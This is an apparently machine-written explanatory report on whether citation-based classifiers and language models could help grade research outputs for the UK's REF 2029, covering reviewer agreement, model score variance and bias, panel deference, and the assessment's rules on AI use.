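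Italy's national assessment graded 590 articles in economics, management and statistics by both peer review and citations. Thelwall and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.40 between two independent reviewers, and 0.54 between the peer-review and citation-based grades. Citations therefore seem to agree with reviewers better than reviewers agree with each other, but the reviewers knew that citations mattered in the exercise and may have looked them up. The peer-review grade also combined two opinions, which reduces random error. If kappas behave roughly like correlations, the kappa between a single reviewer and the citation-based grade would have been about 0.45, not far above the 0.40 between reviewers.

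Italy's research agency described the agreement between reviewers and citation measures as good or more than adequate. *Do they agree?* (Baccini, 2015) re-examined the agency's results for all fields and found kappas between 0.09 and 0.42, which Baccini rates as fair at best. The kappa of 0.54 for economics is above this range. Weighted kappas depend on how much near misses count as agreement, so figures from different analyses are hard to compare.

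To test how often reviewers agree, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which reviews full papers, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the kappa was about 0.34.

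Two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, and the other would have rejected about half of the papers that either one accepted. Some of these were borderline, and counting borderline cases as agreement lowers the overall disagreement rate to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. They agreed least about which papers to choose for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

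Single reviewers agree with each other less often than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer put the two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Random and systematic error

A machine could easily be more consistent than this, but consistency is only worth having if the remaining errors are small. Suppose that each reader's grade for a paper is typically 0.6 of a grade too high or too low, and that the errors on different papers are unrelated. The error in a department's average is then typically:

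error in the average = 0.6 ÷ √(number of papers)

For 36 papers, this is 0.1. Now take a machine with no random error at all that marks qualitative research down by 0.1. For departments that submit only qualitative work, the errors compare as follows:

| Papers submitted | Readers' typical error | Machine's error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 144 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

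The machine's error is smaller than the readers' for the smallest department, the same at 36 papers, and larger for departments with more papers. If only a quarter of a department's work were qualitative, the machine's error would be 0.025, and the readers would need to score 576 papers to match it.

The readers' column shows a best case, in which readers share no prejudice against qualitative work, no department gets the same strict reader for all its papers, and errors are as likely to raise a grade as to lower it. The last condition doesn't hold at the ends of the scale, where random errors narrow the gaps between departments.

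A language model's scores have random error, because it can give the same article different scores, and systematic error, because its average score for the article may be wrong. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random error.

### What repeated runs add

Recent models' scores still vary between runs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review 10 conference papers 10 times each. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores for a paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 rating points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash it was 1.24, so a single score from that model would depend much more on chance.

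Some models give highly repeatable scores that hardly distinguish one article from another. In the study of 58 Sheffield articles, Langfeldt and colleagues sent Gemini 2.0 Flash the PDFs 1,740 times, and 1,657 of its scores were 3.

Averaging helps because it shows how close the model came to giving a different answer. In an example from Thelwall and Yang, ChatGPT-4o mini scored the same article 3\* five times, but assigned a probability of between 8% and 18% to 4\*. The article therefore probably belongs slightly above one that the model would only ever score 3\*. Over enough runs, the model would sometimes answer 4\*, which would raise the average above 3.

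*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) illustrates the effect with four invented articles:

| Article | Expert grade | Model's five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The average is correct only for B, but it puts the four articles in the right order.

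The benefit of more runs depends on how strongly two runs correlate with each other. If *r* is that correlation and *k* is the number of runs, then:

corr(average of *k* runs, grade) = corr(one run, grade) × √(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*))

Suppose that scores from two runs correlate at *r* = 0.5 and that scores from a single run correlate with the departmental proxy at 0.200. Averaging five runs raises the correlation with the proxy to 0.258, and averaging 30 raises it to 0.278, so most of the gain comes from the first few runs. No number of runs could raise it above 0.283, which is the correlation between the proxy and the model's long-run average.

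Tests on health and life-science articles support this. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, the average of five scores correlated better with quality than a single score in all 16 comparisons. Taking the most common score instead discards information that an average keeps. In the table above, the most common score is 3 for every article. This may explain why, in *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), taking the most common answer improved accuracy in only 14 of 64 set-ups. Ten runs in that study agreed closely on two classification tasks, with average kappas of 0.885 and 0.760.

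In the same study, the Llama 3.3 70B model gave identical answers in all ten runs for 100 samples on one task, but it was correct on only 31 of them.

Repeating a prompt cannot correct for the effect of its wording. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* tested Gemma 3 27B with differently worded prompts that had the same meaning, and the correlation between its scores and research quality ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Averaging over several wordings worked well for all the models tested, but no single wording did. The best prompts for Gemma were almost the worst for one of OpenAI's small models.

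Averaging scores over many runs cannot remove a preference that is present in every run, such as one for certain topics, methods or writing styles. If a model's scores vary by 0.3 from run to run and it marks interview studies down by 0.1, averaging 30 runs reduces the random error to about 0.05, but interview studies are still marked down by 0.1.

### Why the scores bunch together

In one run with whole-number scores, Gemma gave a 3\* to 2,643 of 2,780 articles. It never gave a score below 2\* in more than 1.6 million requests, although the human scorer gave about 1% of the articles a 1\*.

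Rounding causes part of the bunching. A model that leans slightly towards 2\* for one article and towards 4\* for another will usually give both 3\*. When the prompt allowed any value between the grades, a set of scores contained 14 to 18 different values instead of two or three, and the ranking tended to improve.

Rounding doesn't explain why low scores are so rare. Asking Gemma for the lowest plausible score lowered its scores but made the ranking worse. Showing models an example of a 1\* article did not systematically lower their scores. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models may give high scores because people often use them for help improving a paper, when encouragement is welcome.

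Scores bunch together in complete reviews too. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used one human rating of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the other reviews with it. Reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of quality, and their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose as quality improved. One human rating is a poor measure of quality, which would make any reviewer's scores appear to rise less with quality, but the human scores were compared with the same measure.

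### Using a machine alongside a panel

Machine predictions that are too unreliable to replace a panel might still help it score consistently. Thelwall and colleagues suggested that the predictions they proposed for interdisciplinary articles could also replace a third reviewer, break a tie or serve as a final check, although they would arrive late and might delay decisions.

A machine is most useful as a second opinion when its errors differ from the reviewer's. If a reviewer and a machine each have a typical error of 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the average of their scores has a typical error of 0.42. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 0.52. A classifier trained on a panel's grades will probably share many of that panel's errors, so it would be less useful as a second opinion than its accuracy suggests.

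Using a model only to break ties limits the harm it can do, because its scores affect only articles on which reviewers disagree. Some units already use citations this way, though separate rules apply to automated scores. Most disagreements that affect funding are between 3\* and 4\*, and a model that nearly always predicts 3\* would resolve nearly all of them as 3\*. A panel would have to use the article's rank within the unit instead. The disputed articles are also likely to be close to the boundary, where a small preference for one research method can decide the grade.

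A panel can use machine scores to flag outliers, rereading the articles on which its grade and the machine's differ widely. Suppose 50 of the panel's 1,000 grades are clearly wrong, and the machine flags 30 of them along with a tenth of the 950 sound ones. The panel would reread 125 articles to correct 30 mistakes, which may be worth the effort. But a model that undervalues interview research would flag interview studies with high grades and overlook those with unfairly low ones, so the panel would recheck only the grades that favoured interview studies.

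Machine scores are more promising for detecting drift within a panel, such as becoming stricter over a year of reading, because a fixed bias matters less. If the panel reads articles in random order, it could compare its grades with rescaled machine scores for the first 1,000 articles and the last 1,000. A machine bias against qualitative work would affect both sets equally and cancel out. If the differences between panel and machine scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, a change of more than about 0.05 of a grade in the average difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The panel would need to use the same version of the model throughout.

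Machine scores cannot show whether one panel grades more strictly than another. A model may score biochemistry higher than veterinary science regardless of quality, so a difference between two panels' grades and the machine's scores could come from the model. Comparing the grades each panel gave to articles that universities submitted to both is a better test of strictness.

Reviewers and authors seem to welcome some machine help with reviewing. In a 2026 pilot, the artificial intelligence conference AAAI provided machine-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the machine-written reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, and that some valued them as a safeguard against variable human reviewing. These opinions don't establish that decisions became more consistent.

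### Whether reviewers defer to a displayed score

A machine's score can act as a check only if readers don't simply adopt it. Some evidence suggests that reviewers move towards other people's scores. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports a field experiment on scientific peer review. In it, 277 medical school staff scored research proposals, saw invented scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers", and could then revise their own, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019). Women were 13.9% more likely than men to change their scores, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*. If readers reacted similarly to machine scores, a biased machine would influence some panel members more than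 others.

The best direct evidence on machine advice comes from outside academic publishing. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving global health. Some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, some saw the recommendation with written reasons, and some saw no recommendation. Those who saw a recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who did not. On subjective criteria, participants followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons, and experts were no less susceptible than the rest.

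Judging whether research is original or significant is also subjective, so a model's reasons might sway a REF panel in the same way. But those reasons are not independent evidence for its score. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave a language model the human grades for 98 outputs in the allied health professions, taken from an internal review modelled on the REF, and asked it to review each one. When the human grade corrected the model's own score, the content of the review tended to change as well. The reviews also agreed with experts more reliably on an output's strengths than on its weaknesses. A panel member who asked a model to justify a wrong grade might therefore get a plausible case for it.

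Asking readers to record a grade before they see the machine's would show how much they change their grade afterwards, but might not stop them from changing it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no significant evidence that reviewers stick to their first score after receiving new information.

A much larger trial found almost no effect from allowing language models, but it didn't test displayed scores. At ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Neither policy let reviewers ask a model to judge a paper. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 under the two policies, and an acceptance rate of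 about 27% under both. Of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey, 22.5% admitted using a model, which would have made the two groups more alike. Similar averages also don't show whether reviewers agreed more with each other.

Readers who deferred to a machine score would agree with each other more, even if the score were bad. Suppose that two readers each move their grades a quarter of the way towards the same machine score. The gap between their grades shrinks by a quarter, whatever the score is. If the machine marks qualitative work down by 0.1, that lowers their grades for that work by 0.025.

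*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) proposes that journals randomly vary who receives a machine's report and compare how much reviewers disagree, which doesn't require knowing the true quality of the papers. However, disagreement could fall either because the report helped reviewers notice the same real flaws or because they copied it. A REF trial could measure copying directly by deliberately altering the scores for some articles, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which REF panel members saw machine scores.

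### One shared error in place of many

Different models make similar judgements, but some of this agreement does not seem to reflect quality as human reviewers see it. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models were more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, especially when the models came from the same family. Some pairs of models from different families agreed less than random decisions would.

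AI reviewers probably share preferences that human reviewers do not. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49, but with human scores at only 0.15. If the scores correlated only because they all reflected paper quality, each AI reviewer's scores would correlate with quality at 0.7 (the square root of 0.49), and human scores would correlate with quality at about 0.21 (0.15 ÷ 0.7). Two human reviewers' scores would then correlate with each other at less than 0.05 (0.21 squared). But at NeurIPS in 2021, the average scores of two committees correlated at 0.58, which implies about 0.3 between single reviewers. Human reviewers may also share some preferences that have nothing to do with quality.

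A shared preference isn't necessarily larger than the prejudices it replaces. If four of a panel's 20 readers mark interview studies down by half a grade, the average penalty is 0.1 of a grade, the same as the machine's in the earlier example. But if two randomly chosen readers grade each study, about a third of the studies will have one prejudiced reader and one fair one, and their disagreements give the panel a chance to notice the prejudice. A machine scoring alone produces no such disagreement, and running it again or adding a second model with the same preference would seem to confirm the low score.

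The same error could also affect an article more than once. A university that used a language model to choose which articles to submit might leave out interview studies that the panel's model would also have underrated. With human reviewers, an article that one committee undervalues may still do well with the next.

However, one shared error is easier to measure than the separate habits of a thousand readers. Specialists could grade a random sample of 400 interview studies, and the average difference between their grades and the machine's rescaled scores would estimate the machine's penalty on such studies. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.06 of a grade. The funder could then add the estimated penalty back to every interview study's score. The correction would be only as fair as the specialists' grades, and it would work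 only for kinds of research that somebody had checked.

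## Rules and safeguards for using automated scores

A funder can limit the damage from a model's errors by deciding which grades it may give and who checks them. The researchers who ran the REF 2021 experiment considered several ways of dividing the work between panels and models. They recommended that the funding bodies run pilots but not yet use predictions to decide any grade.

### Four ways to divide the work

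The simplest option is to have the model grade a fixed share of the articles. For example, panel members could grade a random half, and the model could train on those grades and then grade the rest. Panels would know from the start how much reading they would save. But the model would have to grade every article in its half, however uncertain the prediction, and Thelwall and colleagues found the resulting shifts in departments' scores unacceptably large.

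A funder could instead accept only the most confident predictions. Suppose that a model's most likely grades for five articles have probabilities of 90%, 85%, 70%, 55% and 45%, and that these probabilities are accurate. Accepting all five predictions would give the right grade 69% of the time on average. Accepting only the two with probabilities of at least 85% would raise this to 87.5%, but people would still have to read the other three articles. In the REF 2021 experiment, accepting only the more confident predictions also raised accuracy but substantially reduced the number of articles with a predicted grade.

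This option also affects which articles people read. A model tends to be most confident about articles that resemble many others, so unusual work would usually go to the panel. But a strong article can look weak by the model's inputs, for example if its author is new, the journal is minor and nobody has cited it yet. If the model confidently gave such an article a low score, the panel would not read it and could not correct the mistake.

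Active learning, which sends readers batches of the articles the model is least certain about until it reaches a set accuracy, led to smaller shifts but would be awkward to organise. Panel chairs need to know how many readers to recruit, but they would not know whether the model would reach its target until several batches were complete. The models reached 85% accuracy in only seven units. In the others, a panel would still have had to read every article.

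Panels could also decide every grade themselves and use the predictions as advice, for instance when two readers disagree. A wrong prediction would then do harm only if it influenced a reader. However, readers may defer to a machine's score, and they save little time if they see the predictions only after reading the articles.

### What researchers would do to score well

Thelwall and colleagues also worried about how researchers would respond. A researcher who wanted a higher grade from the classifier could ask colleagues for citations, move to a highly cited topic, or choose a prestigious journal over a specialist one that suited the work better. Adding a co-author from a foreign university could raise the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, which were all inputs to the classifier.

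Retraining would partly correct for researchers adapting their work to the model. If everyone added co-authors, panels' grades would no longer rise with the number of authors, and a classifier trained on those grades would give author numbers less weight. But by then researchers would have spent years on projects chosen to suit the old model.

Authors could adapt to a language model much more quickly than to citation-based scores, because citations take years to collect, while an author can add a claim of novelty to a draft in a few minutes. Experiments on conference papers suggest that rewording alone can raise a score. Traag and Waltman estimate that a 4* output brought in about £8,000 a year more than a 3* output in 2017–18, so even a small chance of a higher grade would be worth the effort.

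The next REF will also include more text that universities write for the assessment. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026) describes a new option to add a 300-word statement about an output's research and contribution where the output does not make these clear. This could help a panel understand an exhibition or a piece of software. But if a language model scored the statements, universities with experienced bid writers would have an advantage.

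### The rules for REF 2029

The final guidance for REF 2029, published on 11 November 2026, prohibits panel members from uploading content to an AI tool and from using AI to generate judgements of quality, according to Salmon (2026) in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*. Roberts reports that the assessment process will use AI only for internal administration. The new rules include *Panel criteria and working methods*, which covers how the 34 sub-panels do their work.

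Some panels may still use citations. The medicine and science main panels and one social sciences sub-panel will use them in different ways, and the arts and humanities panel will not use them. This division fits the evidence fairly well, since citations agree best with panel grades in medicine and science. Sub-panels will now identify interdisciplinary outputs for monitoring, instead of universities flagging them. This should produce a more consistent set of articles than the universities' flags did in 2021, provided the sub-panels apply the definition in similar ways.

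Research England, the funding body that manages the REF team, is also cautious about what comes after 2029. Catriona Firth, its interim head of research environment, said the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money depends on it, as Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reported on 2 December. She did not rule out change, but Salmon quotes her as wanting any new method to be robust and "also widely perceived to be robust". She thought the perceptions of policymakers and researchers might be a bigger obstacle than the ability of the best models, which is improving rapidly.

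Firth's objection is strongest against an experiment that decides grades. A model could instead score the articles the panels are grading without any panel member seeing the results, and no university's money would be at risk. The funding bodies would have to authorise this trial separately and keep the grades of individual outputs until they had finished the comparison. Without it, they will have to plan the following exercise using much the same evidence they have now, including an experiment that nobody can repeat.

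At the conference where Firth spoke, Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute suggested that the ban on AI judgements would become increasingly difficult to sustain. Reviewers at the ICML conference had a similar ban, and more than a fifth of those who answered a survey admitted breaking it. REF panel members are a smaller and more carefully chosen group, but they have many outputs to read. Published articles are easy to paste into a chatbot, and a panel would have trouble telling whether a member had done so.

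### How universities prepare their submissions

The ban also doesn't cover the earlier stage when universities decide which outputs to submit. Each university must have a code of practice that explains how it makes these decisions. In its January 2026 guidance for the codes, REF 2029 asks universities to explain how they do or do not use quantitative indicators. The guidance has no section on AI, but a star grade from a language model would arguably be a quantitative indicator. The deadline for approving codes was 28 August 2026, more than two months before the final REF guidance appeared, so universities settled their procedures without it.

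Research England commissioned a study of how universities were using generative AI in their preparations. *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025) is by Watermeyer, Lawrie Phipps of the education technology body Jisc, and two colleagues. The study used focus groups with academic and professional staff, interviews with senior leaders, a review of university policies and an online survey, according to the University of Bristol's *REF-AI project*. The fieldwork ran from May to August 2025.

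The researchers found that generative AI was widely used in some form across the 16 universities they studied, which included both Russell Group and newer institutions. Some universities used it to collect evidence of their research's impact and help write it up, some were building their own tools, and some used it to review and score research. Because the participants were anonymous, the study does not identify the universities that use AI to score outputs. A sample of 16 also cannot show how common such scoring is among the more than 150 institutions that take part in the REF.

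Nearly 400 academics and professional staff answered the survey, and between 54% and 75% strongly opposed the use of generative AI, depending on the part of the REF in question. Developing impact case studies was the most popular use, with 23% support. These percentages may overstate opposition across universities, since people with strong views are more likely to answer such a survey.

Opposition was concentrated in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and among people who did not use the tools. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reported that humanities scholars were particularly opposed and senior staff were more supportive. Lack of experience may explain some of the hostility, but automated scores also have the least evidence behind them in the humanities. The REF 2021 experimenters also distrusted machine grades for history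 articles.

A few universities have published rules. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help with modelling a submission and with editing, but requires people to make all decisions about quality and selection. Modelling may be hard to keep separate from selection, since it can involve comparing the likely results of different selections. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* requires staff to record where they used AI and how people then checked it. The checks it lists, such as verifying facts and looking for invented references, would catch errors in a draft but not a biased score.

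The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) covered 44 universities. Only 12 had separate guidance on AI in research, and the guidance at 27 concentrated on teaching and student assessment.

### Whether a shared tool would be fairer

Watermeyer and his colleagues recommend national oversight, including a governance framework for AI in the REF, and suggest a high-quality AI platform that all universities could use. They argue that a university's ability to gain a competitive advantage from these tools depends on its money and expertise. A rich university could build and test its own scorer while a poor one relied on a public chatbot. REF 2021 cost an estimated £471 million, about £3 million per university, and newer universities have less to spend on preparing submissions. Their staff were among the more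 enthusiastic about AI, according to the University of Bristol.

A shared tool would remove some of this inequality between universities but could increase inequality between kinds of research. Suppose a department has 100 eligible outputs, 30 of which are interview studies as good as the rest, and submits the 40 with the highest machine scores. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the tool marks interview studies down by 0.1, the department will submit about 8 interview studies instead of 12.

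Only some universities would make this mistake with private tools, but all of them would make it with a shared tool, and interview research would lose a third of its place in the national assessment. However, auditors could find and correct the fault in a shared tool once for everybody, whereas people outside a university may be unable to examine its private scorer.

The REF 2029 rule that submissions should be representative of a unit's research might catch the problem. Each unit must write a statement on how it achieved this. Panels will not score the statement directly and will use it only as background when they assess the unit's research environment. A department could still use it to check its own selection, by comparing the share of interview studies among all its outputs with the share among those it plans to submit.

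### Rules in other countries

The European Research Council (ERC), which awards the EU's main grants for individual researchers, forbids reviewers to use AI to summarise a proposal or assess its merit. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) bases the ban on two separate principles. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential, and they must not delegate their judgement. The ban therefore also covers models running on a reviewer's own computer, which would keep the proposal confidential but still involve delegating judgement. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language, under conditions that protect the proposal.

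Only the second principle matters much for the REF, because most of the outputs are already public. Some funders have taken the opposite approach. The handbook *Funding by Algorithm* includes a case study of using AI to score grant proposals before human review at the Spanish foundation "la Caixa".

Italy's 2004–2010 research assessment is the closest precedent for accepting only confident machine grades, because it graded articles automatically only where citations and journal impact agreed. The rule was simple enough for any researcher to check, unlike a classifier with 1,000 inputs. But researchers could also see from it exactly which journals to aim for, and it relied on a kind of journal measure that many universities have since agreed not to use.

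Australia and New Zealand have stopped running their comparable exercises, Excellence in Research for Australia and the Performance-Based Research Fund. Ending the assessment avoids biased grades, but a government that still funds university research then has to divide the money some other way. Using grant income or past funding would favour universities that were already well funded.

### Leaving out names and journals

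Hiding authors' names and affiliations is the simplest safeguard. When researchers changed the affiliation on identical papers, models favoured famous universities. Hiding these details removes that advantage, except where a model recognises the paper. This becomes harder as models are given more of an article, because a full text usually includes affiliations and acknowledgements, and may name the university that gave ethical approval or show whose earlier work the authors cite most. Hiding identities also doesn't change a model's preference for certain topics or methods, so most of the indirect effects would remain.

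The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks funders and universities not to judge an article by its journal. REF 2029 encourages universities to consider DORA and CoARA, a similar European-led agreement, when they select outputs, but does not require them to follow either.

A scorer can comply with DORA and still favour prestigious journals because, as the REF 2021 team found, the wording of abstracts reveals much the same information as the journal does. Language models in the REF studies were never given the journal's name, but they may still reward the style of its abstracts. Testing for this would require articles of equal quality from different journals, and panel grades are not a neutral way to identify them because journals may influence panels too. DORA also does not rule out careful use of an article's own citations, so it would not prevent scorers from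 disadvantaging rarely cited fields and methods.

### Limiting where the machine's scores count

Ranking articles within their field and year stops newer articles from gaining an advantage over older ones and generously scored subjects from gaining funding at the expense of others. It works badly in small fields. REF 2029 covers outputs published from 2021 to 2028, so if classics again had only 55 usable articles, each year would have about seven, and moving up one place would be worth about 14 percentile points. Ranking also doesn't remove any preference between specialities in the same field, and it gives a field no credit for an unusually good year.

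Excluding fields where the scores are inaccurate would keep the most random grades out of the funding formula. But within a field, the scores can be much less accurate for some articles than the average suggests. For example, a classifier that is right for 72% of a field's articles could be right for 75% of those in the main specialities but only 45% of those in a speciality that makes up a tenth of the field. The funder should therefore test accuracy within fields as well as between them, at least where there are enough articles.

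Grading some subjects with a model and others with people can also shift funding between them. Economics and law share a main panel's budget, and the REF 2021 classifiers predicted grades well in economics but badly in law. If a model graded economics while people graded law, the subject graded more generously at 4* would gain money at the other's expense. The funder could prevent most of this by giving economics the same share of each grade as its panel had awarded to a random sample.

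Having people grade every small submission would protect small departments from large swings caused by one or two machine errors. It would do nothing about bias in large departments, and it could create a new unfairness because machine errors narrow the gaps between departments. In the earlier example of a model that was right 70% of the time, a strong department's funding score fell from 67.5 to 55.9. An equally strong department just small enough for human grading would keep its 67.5 and receive about a fifth more money per researcher. Correcting the machine's grades for regression toward the mean would reduce this difference but make chance errors larger.

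### Publishing tests for each group

Publishing the differences between machine and panel scores by gender, ethnicity, disability, university type and research method would reveal unfairness that an overall accuracy figure hides. The differences cannot show whether the machine or the panel was biased, so the funder would need specialists to reread a sample of the affected articles. It would also need to decide in advance how large a difference would lead to a correction. Otherwise, the results could come out after the funding had been distributed, with each university arguing for the threshold that suited it.

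These tests may become harder in 2029. The REF 2021 team could compare grades by ethnicity and disability because universities had attributed each output to a member of staff. REF 2029 drops this attribution to focus the assessment on departments instead of individuals. Universities must still show that each output has a real connection with someone they employed, so the REF team might still be able to match outputs to staff, but it would need to plan for this before the submission deadline in November 2028.

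Universities are better placed to test their own tools because they hold their staff's records. They must carry out an equality impact assessment of how they select outputs, and they may use mock exercises to inform it. A university that scored its outputs with a language model could compare the model's scores with its readers' grades for women and men, or for disabled and non-disabled staff. The assessment must cover legally protected characteristics but need not cover research methods. The REF's diversity panel will not formally review each university's assessment.

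### Reasons and appeals

Tests on groups cannot detect mistakes about single articles. A right to reasons or an appeal would help with these mistakes, but REF panels currently offer neither. Universities must let staff appeal against decisions about whether they count as researchers for the REF, but the guidance does not require an appeal process for the selection of outputs. If a university left out an article because a chatbot gave it a low score, the researcher could complain to the funding bodies only if the university had departed from its own code of practice.

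The reasons for a score would have to come from a person. Few citations might be the true reason a trained classifier gave an article a low score, but that wouldn't tell the author what was wrong with the research. A language model can write a detailed critique, but its criticisms may simply fit whatever score it has given. An independent reader who had not seen the score would give reasons the author could dispute.

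Appeals could also favour universities that have staff to prepare them. Take the earlier department with 12 articles that the panel graded 4*. On average, the model would miss 3.6 of them and wrongly give a 4* to 1.2 weaker articles. A well-staffed department would appeal against the low grades but not the high ones, and if all its appeals succeeded, it would have 13.2 articles at 4*. An identical department without the staff to appeal would have 9.6. Rereading a random sample from every department would correct errors in both directions, whether or not anyone had appealed.
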